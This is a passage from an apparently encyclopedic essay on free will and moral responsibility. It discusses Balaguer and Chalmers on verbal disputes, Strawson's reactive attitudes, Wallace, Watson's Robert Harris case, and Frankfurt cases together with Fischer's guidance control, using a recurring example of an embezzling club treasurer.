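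Stating the questions separately makes it easier to see where philosophers disagree. Lewis would answer yes to the first, so the second would not worry him. Fischer can answer no to the first and still hold that people are to blame for many things. Van Inwagen answers no to both and concludes that if anyone has ever been to blame for anything, determinism is false.

### Whether "able" is another word to bar

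Balaguer thinks the first of these problems is also about words. In *A Dialogue on Free Will*, he applies the Consequence Argument to Jay, who orders chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. According to that argument, if determinism is true, Jay had no choice about his order, because the past and the laws of nature entail it, and he had no choice about them.

If we read "has a choice" in Moore's way, with an unspoken "if one had chosen otherwise", then nobody has a choice about the past or the laws, since anyone who chose to change them would fail. But Jay did have a choice about his ice cream, because if he had chosen vanilla he would have got it. On this reading, the argument has true premises about the past and the laws but a false conclusion about Jay. If "has a choice" instead means what incompatibilists take it to mean, the argument succeeds. Balaguer concludes that whether it succeeds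 depends on how we ought to interpret "has a choice", "can" and "able". He grants that the argument's intuitive appeal is some evidence for the incompatibilist meaning, but other cases prompt compatibilist intuitions.

We can try barring "able" and related words as well. Van Inwagen and his compatibilist opponent agree that Jay would have had vanilla if he had chosen it. They also agree that, given determinism, the past and the laws of nature left chocolate as the only possible choice. It is hard to find another sentence they disagree about, which under the test suggests that their dispute is verbal.

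Chalmers allows for an exception. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right. If we bar "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement, yet it seems wrong to say they never had one. Chalmers calls such disputes *bedrock* disputes, and he thinks that for philosophers like van Inwagen "what an agent could have done" expresses a bedrock concept. He also warns that the claim to have reached bedrock is rarely plausible, since otherwise anyone could use it to defend any verbal dispute as substantive. His method cannot establish whether the claim is plausible here, so it cannot settle the argument between van Inwagen and Balaguer.

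But Chalmers also suggests asking what role we want a concept to play and then seeing what can play it. Van Inwagen gives "able" a role when he argues that fault requires ability because it is wrong to advise people to do what they are unable to do. Advice clearly requires that the person would succeed if she chose to follow it. There would be no point in telling the treasurer to leave the money alone if the bank were going to pay it out whatever she decided. It is much less clear that advice also requires the whole past to leave her choice open, since the advice would itself be one of the causes of her choice. If advice requires only that she would succeed if she chose to follow it, van Inwagen's argument does not show that determinism removes fault. If blame requires an open choice for some other reason, we need to know that reason, and it will concern what is fair to the treasurer, not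 what "able" means.

### Balaguer and the tenth planet

Balaguer's larger conclusion is that we learn nothing of interest about how people decide by finding out what "free will" means. He argues for it by analogy in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*. He supposes that astronomers have found an object beyond Pluto, which he calls Wilma, and know its size, composition and orbit. Two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, are studying how people use the word "planet". If Carstairs is right about the word, Wilma is a planet, and if Caruthers is right, it isn't. So whether "There is a tenth planet in our solar system" is true depends on which linguist is right (Balaguer counts Pluto as the ninth). But the linguists are not doing astronomy, and their answer would not give the astronomers any new fact about the solar system.

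In another version, nobody yet knows whether Wilma exists. Caruthers says he can answer the question about the tenth planet anyway, because even if Wilma exists, it is not a planet. He may be right, but he has learned nothing about whether Wilma exists.

According to Balaguer, philosophers who argue about what free will is are in the linguists' position. They could instead list precisely defined kinds of freedom. *Humean freedom* is the ability to act and choose according to one's desires. *Frankfurtian freedom*, named after Harry Frankfurt, is the ability to control, through desires about one's desires, which of them lead to action. *Libertarian freedom* requires, by definition, that some choices be undetermined. It is obvious which of these are compatible with determinism, so the debate about compatibilism is about which kind deserves the name "free will". Anyone who knew which kinds people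 have would know everything about human decisions that bears on the matter. Which kinds people have is independent of which kind deserves the name, so people might have libertarian freedom even if compatibilism is true, because "free will" might refer to one of the less demanding kinds.

Balaguer argues that we don't need to know what free will is before we start looking for it, because we can define new terms and look for whatever they describe, as astronomers can look for Wilma without a theory of the word "planet". He thinks analysing free will is useful, since each new analysis gives us another kind of freedom to look for. But he thinks the argument over which analysis is correct is irrelevant to human nature.

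Balaguer argues that the dispute over free will is about the meaning of a term, as a dispute over "planet" is, even though blame seems to depend on free will. Suppose we knew which kinds of freedom people have but not which kind moral responsibility requires. We would seem not to know whether people are responsible. Balaguer replies that we could define a kind of responsibility for each kind of freedom, so that R1 requires only the freedom F1, R2 requires only F2, and so on. We would already know which of these kinds of responsibility people have, and would lack only the knowledge of which one is called "moral responsibility". He thinks we could not choose between them by asking which is fair, because each brings its own kind of fairness. To ask which is *really* fair, he says, is to ask about the ordinary notion of fairness, which is again a question about meaning.

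That last step goes too far. Suppose two judges agree about everything that went on in the treasurer's mind and brain. They also agree that she has the kind of responsibility that goes with Humean freedom and lacks the kind that goes with libertarian freedom. One thinks she ought to go to prison because she deserves it, and the other thinks that would be wrong. Telling them that they have two notions of fairness does not help them decide what to do with her. Chalmers treats "ought" as one of his clearest examples of a bedrock expression, and if he is right, the judges have a real disagreement. Balaguer can still say that they don't disagree about how people make decisions, which is the claim he most wants to defend, but that doesn't make their disagreement verbal.

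Balaguer's own deflation leaves an empirical question, which is mainly whether people have libertarian freedom. He thinks it is fairly obvious that they have Humean freedom and most of the other compatibilist kinds. He argues that libertarian freedom depends on *torn decisions*, in which someone has reasons for two or more options, cannot tell which is best, and just chooses. In his view, such a decision is libertarian-free if, at the moment of choice, the tied options have roughly equal probabilities, given the whole state of the world and the laws, and nothing else has a significant causal influence on which one the person takes. He holds that there is no good evidence either way, from genetics or neuroscience.

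Even a complete answer might tell us little about the greedy treasurer. She wanted a car, expected nobody to check the books and, as far as the story goes, never hesitated, so she did not make a torn decision. Balaguer treats whether it is fair to blame her as a question for ethics.

### The same trouble with "moral responsibility"

Philosophers who drop the term "free will" and argue about moral responsibility instead may have exchanged one ambiguous phrase for another. The risk is greater because so many now define free will in terms of moral responsibility, so any ambiguity in "moral responsibility" carries over to "free will". In *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, Morris (2023) reports something close to a consensus on defining it this way.

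In his earlier essay, Morris proposed that everyone use "moral responsibility" in the same sense. If calling people responsible meant only that punishing them does some good, incompatibilists would readily agree that people in a deterministic world are responsible, and there would seem to be little to dispute. He therefore reserves the term for the kind of responsibility that would justify reward and punishment purely as repayment. To find out whether two philosophers disagree about it, he uses the test of the all-knowing judge of the dead, but stipulates that the people being judged lived in a deterministic world. A compatibilist who thinks the judge should still treat the wrongdoer worse, as Fischer seems to, disagrees with the sceptics about moral responsibility in this sense. Compatibilists who claim only that people make conscious choices without undue pressure are defending something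 Morris expects nearly every incompatibilist to grant.

Philosophers in this debate have found it hard to agree on what "desert" means. Morris quotes the compatibilist Michael McKenna, who wrote that nearly everyone in the debate is after a responsibility that entails desert, but admitted that he had no clear sense of what anyone there meant by it. Manuel Vargas said that Pereboom's basic desert was exactly the sense that mattered, but Pereboom doubted that they had the same thing in mind. In *Further Reflections on The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert* (2019), McKenna later answered objections from Pereboom and Dana Nelkin and defended the claim that the debate can continue without basic desert.

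McKenna's claim seems right, and it means that Morris's proposal is too narrow. The members of the chess club might have no wish to see the treasurer punished and still resent her, end their friendships with her and expect her to be ashamed. They might disagree about whether this is fair if she never had any control over what made her greedy. Morris doubts that being an appropriate target of resentment can mean much if reward and punishment have nothing to do with it, but the members can state their disagreement without the word "responsible". They can ask whether the origins of her greed make each response unfair, from unfriendliness to a prison sentence.

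### Whether to keep the phrase

Joshua May (2014), in *On the Very Concept of Free Will*, thinks that the diagnosis behind the claim that we can drop "free will" without loss is mistaken. He argues that it is uncharitable to suppose that philosophers have simply confused two meanings of the phrase, and that there is no independent evidence that it has two. He proposes that people apply a single concept by looking for *liberty* and *ensurance*. Liberty is having at least two genuine options, and ensurance means that the action depends in the right way on the person's mental states and surroundings. People say that someone acted freely when both seem to be present, and that she didn't when both seem to be absent. When only one seems to be present, they have no clear answer. In everyday life the two are nearly always present or absent together, but philosophical arguments separate them, because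 determinism seems to threaten liberty and chance seems to threaten ensurance.

This account of the confusion is more believable than the idea that each side has picked its own meaning from a dictionary. But it is a weaker objection to Chalmers than it looks, because a dispute can be broadly verbal without involving two meanings, as when Sue's friends shared one concept of lying. If two philosophers agree about what options the treasurer had and how her act depended on her mind, and disagree only about whether this adds up to free will, the test still counts their dispute as verbal. Balaguer also thinks that the ordinary concept is "something of a mess", and infers that there is no correct answer to whether free will is compatible with determinism.

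The better argument for keeping the phrase is that people's interests depend on it. Chalmers accepts that what a word *ought* to mean can be a substantive question. Someone who thinks talk of free will helps us judge conduct has a reason to use the phrase for freedom1, so that we can go on saying people have free will. Someone who thinks such talk supports retributive punishment has a reason to use it for freedom2, so that we can deny that they do.

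Kelly McCormick's *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* (2022) approaches the choice through theories of how words refer. On one theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description people associate with it, so if no one has made a pact with Satan, there are no witches. On another, it refers to whatever kind of thing the standard examples belong to. In Hilary Putnam's example, if cats turned out to be robots controlled by Martians, we would conclude that cats are robots, not that there are no cats. Shaun Nichols holds that "free will" can work in either way, so Galen Strawson can be right that free will doesn't exist and Vargas can be right that it exists but isn't what we thought. Balaguer doubts that the phrase ever works like "cat". He says that if we found that Martians were controlling all our choices, we would conclude that we had no free will, not that free will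 consists in being controlled by Martians.

McCormick thinks that practical interests should decide between the two conventions, and that Nichols is wrong to accept both. Suppose that at a witch trial, a friend of the accused says there are no witches, while a scholar who uses "witch" for people with a knowledge of pagan medicine says there are. If both statements are true, the accused may die because of the ambiguity. In the free will debate, McCormick finds that sceptics tend to worry about harming people who don't deserve it, while those who want to keep the phrase tend to worry about victims. McCormick gives priority to the victims, and so thinks everyone should keep saying that free will exists.

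The witch trial is an awkward example for that conclusion, because there the strict convention protects the accused. Sceptics such as Gregg Caruso, who wants to abandon talk of free will, can argue that a strict convention would protect prisoners too. Victims may not need the phrase, since the treasurer can owe the club £5,000 and an apology whether or not anyone describes her as having free will.

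## P. F. Strawson: starting from how we hold one another responsible

Neither physics nor the study of how people use words can settle whether the greedy treasurer deserves prison. P. F. Strawson thought philosophers should look at what people are doing when they hold one another responsible. His lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the modern source of the practice claim, that holding people responsible needs no support from metaphysics.

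### The optimist and the pessimist

Strawson imagines a debate between an *optimist* and a *pessimist*. The optimist thinks that determinism would not undermine blame and punishment, and defends them as useful for regulating behaviour. Schlick was an optimist in this sense. The pessimist replies that just punishment implies guilt, guilt implies responsibility, responsibility implies freedom, and freedom implies that determinism is false. Strawson says he does not know what the thesis of determinism is. He assumes only that, if it makes sense at all, it applies to all behaviour alike, and his main argument depends on this assumption.

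The optimist admits that responsibility requires freedom, but takes this to mean only the absence of compulsion, insanity and the like. If the pessimist wants a more positive account, the optimist can add that people often know what they are doing and act for the reasons they think they have. Determinism is compatible with all of this. The pessimist then asks why such freedom should make blame just, and the optimist can only repeat that blaming free people does some good. Strawson agrees with the pessimist that this is the wrong kind of reason. Club members who reproached the treasurer only to improve her behaviour would be managing her, much as one trains a dog not to steal food.

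Strawson proposes a compromise in which the optimist admits that an account based on usefulness leaves out something vital, and the pessimist stops assuming that this missing element depends on determinism being false. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi writes that Strawson wants each side to "stop talking one step earlier", the optimist before bringing up consequences and the pessimist before bringing up determinism.

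### Resentment and the objective attitude

Strawson emphasizes how much we mind what other people feel towards us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt will make you feel a resentment that the accident won't. Resentment and gratitude are reactions to how others regard us. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt is a reaction to our own disregard for others. All these attitudes involve a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill, and Strawson thinks that making this demand is the same thing as being prone to the attitudes. We do not first work out that someone owed us respect and then decide to be angry.

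Two kinds of plea soften resentment. Some show that the act did not express ill will, such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative." The treasurer at gunpoint can make this kind of plea. She showed the members no contempt, so they can still expect goodwill from her and resent its absence on other occasions. Other pleas concern the agent, such as "He's only a child" or "He's a hopeless schizophrenic." Someone who makes this kind of plea is asking us to stop making the ordinary demand for goodwill on that person, as we might with the deluded treasurer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the now standard names for the two kinds, *excuses* and *exemptions*, come from the philosopher Gary Watson.

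We tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude* towards people we exempt. We see them as people to manage, treat, train or avoid. This leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. We can fight someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel with him. We can also see normal adults this way for a while, out of curiosity or "as a refuge, say, from the strains of involvement". Strawson thinks the optimist's defence of punishment shocks the pessimist because it seems to recommend the objective attitude towards all offenders.

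Exemption therefore takes something away from the exempted person. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), a conference talk published by Biopolitical Philosophy, objects to the assumption behind Strawson's exempted categories that responsible agents are only, or at least typically, adults whose minds work in the usual way. If the club manages an autistic member's complaints but never answers them, that member loses the chance to argue, apologise and forgive. A theory that equates fitness for relationships with being normal can permit that treatment without anyone asking what the person can do.

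### Three arguments about determinism

Paul Russell (2011), in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, separates three arguments in Strawson's lecture, which he calls rationalist, naturalist and pragmatic. The rationalist argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We withhold resentment either because an act showed no ill will or because the agent is unfit for ordinary adult relationships.
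2. Determinism does not imply that nobody ever shows ill will. Only a "reign of universal goodwill" would bring that about.
3. Determinism does not imply that everybody is unfit, because unfitness is a matter of abnormality, and abnormality cannot be the universal condition.
4. So determinism gives us no reason, by the standards we already use, to stop resenting people.

Strawson adds that believing someone's behaviour is determined is never in fact our reason for exempting them from responsibility. Children become responsible gradually, but it would be grotesque to suppose that their conduct gradually escapes determinism. A psychoanalyst who speaks of restoring a patient's freedom means that the patient has begun to act on conscious purposes.

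If this argument works, it gives the practice claim nearly all the support it needs. Russell thinks it fails at the third step, because Strawson confuses being abnormal with being incapacitated. If a virus blinded everyone, blindness would be normal, but nobody could see. The pessimist fears that determinism would leave everyone without some power that responsibility requires, which is not contradictory. To dispel this fear, Strawson would have to say which powers responsibility requires, and he says little about them.

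The naturalist argument is that we could not give up the reactive attitudes even if some general truth gave us a reason to. Our commitment to ordinary relationships goes too deep, and having them means being open to resentment and gratitude. In a later book, quoted by McKenna and Russell, Strawson calls our disposition to these attitudes "naturally secured against arguments" that they are unwarranted. Watson's response was "So what if it's true?" If Strawson is right, belief in determinism will not end resentment, but resentment may still be unfair.

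Russell also distinguishes the general disposition to feel an emotion from particular instances of it. People cannot rid themselves of the capacity for fear, but they can stop fearing a spider once they learn that it is harmless. A sceptic can likewise accept Strawson's view that people will always be liable to resentment and still argue, each time, that the particular instance is unjustified. Hill (2024), in *Strawsonian Hard Determinism*, goes further, arguing that Strawson's deepest commitments support a form of hard determinism, the view that determinism is true and rules out responsibility. Hill thinks that only historical accident has tied those commitments to compatibilism, and that this version of hard determinism, unlike earlier ones, would not require us to revise our practices.

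In his pragmatic argument, Strawson supposes that we could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes. He says that it would then be rational to decide by "the gains and losses to human life", and that the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. He adds that people who think determinism would make it rational to give up the attitudes have never explained how its falsity would make it rational to keep them.

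This argument would give us a reason to keep the practice, but it would not show that any particular person is to blame. It also resembles the optimist's reasoning, since it defends the practice as a whole by its effects on our lives. As Russell points out, even if we chose to keep the attitudes, we would have to drop them under their own rules wherever an excuse or exemption applied, and if the pessimist is right, one always applies. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Menges, in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, mentions reformers who would replace blame with less harmful criticism, and who may find a model in Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Sceptics such as Pereboom, who would keep apologies and reconciliation, also deny that we must choose between resenting people and managing them.

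### Hieronymi and the society of drunks

Hieronymi thinks that readers have missed Strawson's main argument. Some take him to rely on a claim about our psychological limits, and others on the point that nobody can use a practice's concepts to question the whole practice. In the abstract of her 2020 book, she objects that neither reading explains why he twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction. She finds the contradiction in the rationalist argument, because exemptions are for outliers and a thesis that applies to everyone cannot make everyone an outlier.

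To explain why exemptions are for outliers, she draws on an essay that Strawson published a year earlier, in which he argued that any society needs some system of mutual demands and that people must meet those demands fairly regularly. Heyndels sets out her main example in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*. It is an imaginary society in which everyone naturally has only the memory, attention and self-control that we have when fairly drunk. Its members would not exempt one another from all demands. Their demands would be easier, and conduct that we resent might not count as ill will among them. If drugs improved everyone's memory, the demands would become stricter.

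This gives Strawson an answer to Russell. If determinism means that we all lack some power, we have always lacked it, and our demands developed among people who lacked it. An incapacity exempts someone only if it makes her much less able than others to meet the demands of her society.

Hieronymi denies that this answer makes whatever is usual right, although it seems to. She describes pressure within any society to settle for what most people manage, and opposing pressure from people who hold out for something better and often become outcasts as a result. The pessimist has another complaint, which her example does not answer. Even among the drunks, some people fall below the easier standard, and they can say that they never had any control over whether they met it. Lowering the standard reduces the number of people who can say this, but it does not answer them.

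Hieronymi recognises what she calls the *crucial objection*, that commitment to a practice does not justify it. She thinks Strawson rejected the demand for justification here, as he had rejected the demand to justify reasoning from past experience. On this view, we can ask whether a particular forecast is well supported, but not whether to learn from experience at all. We can also ask whether the members should resent this treasurer, but not whether anyone should ever resent anyone. Heyndels agrees that this is what Strawson meant, but doubts that it will convince incompatibilists that their question is meaningless. He suggests that their dissatisfaction is part of the practice, which includes a longing for better standards.

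If Heyndels is right, the sceptic can question the whole practice of holding people responsible by using standards the practice already contains. Britain shot soldiers for desertion in the First World War, some of whom doctors would now treat for trauma, and pardoned them in 2006. People had come to think that a reason for mercy they already accepted applied more widely than earlier generations had thought. A sceptic claims that it applies more widely still. The sceptic may be wrong, but Strawson's framework allows this kind of claim.

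### R. Jay Wallace: when blame is fair

Wallace (1994), in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, argues that a person is responsible if it is fair to hold her responsible. We hold her responsible when we apply to her a moral demand that we accept, and either are liable to feel resentment, indignation or guilt when someone breaches it or believe that such feelings would be appropriate. A calm judge who feels none of these emotions can therefore hold the treasurer responsible. Wallace's list of attitudes is shorter than Strawson's and leaves out gratitude, so his theory explains blame much more fully than praise.

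Wallace's main opponent is an incompatibilist who thinks a principle underlies our excuses and exemptions. The obvious candidate is that it is unfair to blame people who could not have done otherwise, which seems to explain why we don't blame a man who was pushed or a woman overwhelmed by a compulsion. If determinism is true, the principle covers everyone. Strawson would still be right that determinism does not make us all ignorant or mad, but this would not answer the incompatibilist, because determinism would give us all the feature that makes ignorance and madness grounds for not blaming someone. Wallace calls this argument the *generalization strategy*.

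Wallace replies that the incompatibilist has found the wrong principle. According to Fischer's (1996) review of the book, Wallace holds that excuses show that the person did nothing wrong, because she made no choice that violated a demand we accept. Unlike the principle about alternatives, this explains why we excuse the treasurer at gunpoint, since no demand we accept requires her to die for £5,000. Exemptions apply to people who lack the power to grasp moral reasons or the power to control their behaviour by them, which Wallace together calls *reflective self-control*. Determinism does not imply that nobody chooses to do wrong. It also does not remove general powers, just as overlooking a checkmate does not remove a chess player's ability to play chess.

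Wallace's principle handles the robbery case better than his opponent's, but it may be incomplete. Incompatibilists can accept his explanation of our present pleas and add that it is also unfair to blame someone for failing to use a power she was unable to use at the time. Russell presses this point by noting that having a power does not give a person control over how she exercises it. Wallace considers requiring such control but objects that this would concede the argument to the incompatibilists. That explains why a compatibilist would resist the requirement, but it doesn't show that the requirement is mistaken.

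Wallace suggests that hypnosis disconnects people from their powers of self-control without destroying them, and that this is why we exempt people who are hypnotized. Fischer asks why determinism would not do the same to anyone who acts without reflecting. Wallace might answer that a hypnotist bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas in an ordinary deterministic decision her reasoning helps cause what she does. This answer fits the greedy treasurer, who planned her theft with care. It fits less well with Fischer's own case, in which someone electronically implants a bad value in a man, along with a short-term disinclination to reflect on it. The man chooses wrongly and his general powers are intact, but Fischer thinks he is not responsible, and concludes that an action's history matters too.

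Hieronymi (2019) discusses Watson's suggestion that people worry about alternatives because it seems unjust to impose a sanction on someone who had no adequate opportunity to avoid it. She asks why the fairness of a sanction depends on such an opportunity. The requirement is easiest to understand for fines and prison, which a state threatens in advance so that people can avoid them. Resentment is less like a fine. The members resent the treasurer because she treated them with contempt, and her contempt would be just as real if she had been bound to feel it. But if they shun her for years, they are doing something to her, and the demand for an opportunity to avoid it regains some of its force.

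### Robert Harris

Gary Watson, who counted himself a follower of Strawson, made Robert Alton Harris the central example of his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. In 1978 Harris took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego to use in a bank robbery, shot the boys dead, and ate what was left of their hamburgers. Most people who read about the murders feel revulsion. When they then read that Harris's father beat him and his mother rejected him, many begin to pity him for his childhood while still being horrified by him.

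One problem is whether Harris was still within reach of moral demands. Watson took blame to be a form of address, which makes sense only if the person blamed can understand what we are demanding. Someone who has rejected every moral consideration seems not to belong to the moral community, so Strawson would have to exempt him. McKenna, in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998), describes this result as treating extreme evil as its own excuse, and defends Strawson's approach against it. A Strawsonian can distinguish a man who cannot understand the demand from one who understands it and doesn't care. Only the first has a claim to exemption. To learn which of them Harris was, we would need to know what he was capable of, which we cannot learn from our revulsion.

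The other problem is Harris's childhood. It is not an excuse in Strawson's sense, because it does not show that he meant no harm, and it need not have destroyed his ability to understand right and wrong. Strawson still lists people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their upbringing among those towards whom we tend to take the objective attitude. In Harris's case, the objective attitude does not simply replace resentment. Agule argues that blame and sympathy both fit such wrongdoers and conflict with each other, so these cases bear more on whether and how to blame than on whether the person is responsible. We feel a milder version of the same conflict towards the treasurer whose greed grew out of beatings and hunger.

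Reading about Harris may also lead people to think that they could have become like him if they had grown up in his house. In *Responsibility and the limits of good and evil*, Robert H. Wallace (2018; not the Wallace who wrote about fairness) explains how this thought threatens Strawson's position. Everyone's conduct can be explained by their history, so the conflict could spread to all blame, and awareness of our own luck seems to weaken our standing to condemn. But Angela Smith, whose criticism of R. Jay Wallace is discussed by Russell, notes that a person can be at fault even if a particular observer lacks the standing to blame him. A club member who once embezzled money should perhaps keep quiet about an embezzling treasurer, but that doesn't make her less guilty.

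Sympathy also probably does not extend to everyone whose upbringing explains their wrongdoing. Suppose a treasurer steals out of greed, and she is greedy because her parents never refused her anything. Her upbringing explains her theft as well as hunger and beatings would, yet few people would pity her for it. Our response to Harris seems to soften because he suffered so much, and determinism does not imply that everyone suffered as he did. The thought about luck is harder to limit to cases like his, because the treasurer did not choose her parents either. Strawson's pleas do not cover that kind of luck, and his son Galen used it to argue that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything.

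## Fischer: responsibility without the ability to do otherwise

Strawson said little about which powers a person needs to be a fair target of resentment. Wallace named some, but critics replied that it may still be unfair to blame someone who was unable to use them at the time. John Martin Fischer, partly in work with Mark Ravizza, has developed the fullest compatibilist answer to that complaint. On his view, called semicompatibilism, determinism may rule out the ability to do otherwise, but fair blame does not require that ability.

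Steward (2025), in *Strawsonian Optimism for Libertarians*, quotes the thought experiment behind this position. In it, respected scientists announce a theory that past events and the laws of nature fully explain everything that happens. Fischer finds it implausible that we should then stop regarding one another as persons and give up resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. As Cyr explains in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, Fischer objects that libertarians leave responsibility hanging "by a thread", because a discovery in physics could abolish it.

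Van Inwagen once wrote that if science gave us compelling reasons to believe in determinism, we should become compatibilists. Fischer calls this "metaphysical flip-flopping". Steward, a libertarian, defends it as an ordinary response to new evidence. She thinks that nobody could act at all in a deterministic world, but she is more certain that people do act, so she would give up the first belief if determinism turned out to be true.

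That seems a reasonable defence. Fischer's wish for a theory that physics cannot threaten is no evidence that such a theory is true. Campbell complained of philosophers who start out sure that people are responsible and then weaken the requirements for responsibility to fit. To avoid that complaint, Fischer needs an independent reason to think that blame does not require alternatives, and he takes one from Harry Frankfurt.

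### A device that does nothing

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that moral responsibility for an act requires the ability to have done otherwise. Nearly everyone in the debate accepted this principle, and excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to appeal to it. Frankfurt objected that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without playing any part in bringing it about.

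Frankfurt's example is about a man called Jones, but the treasurer can take his place. Suppose she has already decided, out of greed, to empty the account when a robber bursts in and threatens to shoot her unless she does. If she is so terrified that she forgets her plan and acts only to save her life, the threat excuses the act, though we may still think badly of her earlier decision. But suppose the threat would have been enough to make her give in, and she instead acts on her plan because she wants the car. Frankfurt thinks she is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened her.

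Someone might reply that she could still have defied the robber and taken the bullet, so Frankfurt imagined a more thorough intervener. Fischer (1998), in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, gives a version of the case that he calls "Assassin". Sam tells his friend Jack that he plans to murder the mayor, whose progressive taxes he dislikes. Jack likes the plan but worries that Sam may waver, so he secretly implants a device in Sam's brain that lets him monitor everything that happens there. If Sam shows any sign of backing out, Jack will use the device to make him decide to kill the mayor and act on the decision, and Sam cannot prevent this. Sam never wavers and shoots the mayor for his own reasons, so the device only monitors him.

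Sam could not have avoided shooting the mayor, yet he seems exactly as blameworthy as he would have been without the device. Frankfurt's explanation is that if we remove the intervener, everything happens as before and for the same reasons. He sees no point in judging people by facts that do not help explain what they did. We accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse because we assume that it *is* the explanation. Frankfurt therefore proposed a new principle, that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He included "only" because, if determinism is true, there may be a sense in which everyone acts as they do because they could not do otherwise, though they may also be doing what they really want to do.

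Robert Kane and David Widerker replied with a dilemma about how the intervener knows when to step in. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. If the twitch is an infallible sign because earlier events fix the decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign is fallible, Jones may still be able to decide otherwise at the last moment, so the example has not removed his alternatives. According to Cohen's *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, Fischer accepts a deterministic version of the example but concludes only that if determinism does remove responsibility, it does not do so by removing alternatives.

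Even if the dilemma fails, "Assassin" does not show that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Jack's device plays no part in Sam's act, whereas if determinism is true, the causes that rule out Sam's alternatives also produce his act. The philosopher Daniel Speak concluded that Frankfurt's examples are irrelevant to determinism and should be ignored in that debate. In *The Importance of Frankfurt-Style Argument*, Fischer grants the difference but argues that the examples show that a lack of alternatives does not by itself remove responsibility. He then asks why a lack of alternatives should matter when it results from a chain of causes that leads to the act. If neither the lack of alternatives nor the causal chain is a problem in itself, he cannot see how the combination could be.

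An incompatibilist can answer that the causal chain is a problem in itself, because it places the source of the act outside the agent. Fischer rejects this position but calls it perfectly plausible, and Pereboom's manipulation cases support it. To resist it, Fischer needs an account of the control people have over their acts even when they have no alternatives.

### Guidance control

A driver turns the steering wheel to the right, and the car goes right. Unknown to her, part of the steering is broken, and the car would not have gone left however she turned the wheel. She still guided the car to the right, and Fischer calls this *guidance control*. If she had also been able to guide it to the left, she would have had *regulative control*, which requires access to alternatives. Sam has guidance control over the shooting but not regulative control. Fischer holds that responsibility requires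 only guidance control.

Steward doubts that a driver in a deterministic world guides anything. She thinks that to act is to settle something that was open until then, and in a deterministic world everything was settled before the driver was born. Fischer can reply that the car still turns because the driver wants it to, and that it would not have turned if she had left the wheel alone. They disagree about whether this is enough for action. The example of the car cannot show that it is, because we ordinarily imagine a driver whose decisions are still open.

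According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person has guidance control over an act when it issues from her own, *moderately reasons-responsive* mechanism. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the act, whether ordinary deliberation or electrical stimulation by Jack's device. Cyr sets out what "moderately" means by separating two abilities:

- *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. Across a range of possible situations with the same laws of nature, the mechanism must recognise reasons for and against the act in a pattern that others can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons.
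- *Reactivity* is the ability to act on reasons. There must be at least one possible situation, again with the same laws, in which the mechanism recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and the person acts on it.

Determinism does not prevent anyone from passing this test, because the test concerns situations with a different past. Even if the past and the laws of nature fixed the treasurer's theft, it may be true that she would have left the money alone if the committee had announced an audit. We also hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated. In Sam's case this was his own deliberation, so we ignore what Jack's device would have done.

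The greedy treasurer passes this test. She would have seen the prospect of an audit as a reason to leave the money alone, and a greater risk of prison as a stronger reason. She also recognises, but disregards, the moral reason that the money belongs to other people. If she had expected someone to check the books in January, she would have acted differently.

The deluded treasurer probably lacks guidance control. If the bank's manager had shown her that the building was in no danger of burning down, or the members had telephoned to say they had never asked her to rescue their savings, she might have taken this as proof that they were too frightened to speak openly. A process that turns every reason to stop into a reason to go on does not recognise reasons in any pattern others can understand. But if one telephone call would have stopped her, she may well have guidance control, and her excuse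 would be ignorance.

Fischer demands little reactivity because if responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason they recognised, nobody would be responsible for giving in to temptation. But he may demand too little. Suppose that a third treasurer craves gambling so strongly that she would leave the account alone only if touching it would set off a bomb. She sees every reason that the greedy treasurer sees, and she would act on a sufficient reason in one possible situation, so by the definition her mechanism is moderately responsive. Yet most people would blame her less, and some would not blame her at all. Fischer could reply that fear of a bomb would bring a different mechanism into play, but then he needs a principled way to tell mechanisms apart. Without one, it is too easy to sort them by whether we want to blame the person.

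The mechanism must also be the person's *own*, which for Fischer and Ravizza means that she has taken responsibility for it. To do this, she must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, and accept that she is a fair target of resentment and the other reactive attitudes for how she uses this power. Her view of herself must also be appropriately based on the evidence. This condition deals with cases like Fischer's man whose bad value was implanted electronically. He can hardly have taken responsibility for a process that somebody installed in him without his knowledge.

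Both greedy treasurers seem to meet this condition. Unless the beatings and the hunger damaged the second woman's grasp of reasons, she has as much control as the first, and Fischer's theory gives no reason to treat them differently. The condition also implies that someone who sincerely concluded, perhaps after reading Einstein, that nobody is ever a fair target of resentment would not have taken responsibility in the required sense. It would be strange if she could escape blame for a theft by holding a philosophical opinion. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that her opinion does not fit the evidence, but their theory was supposed to explain whether people are fair targets of resentment.

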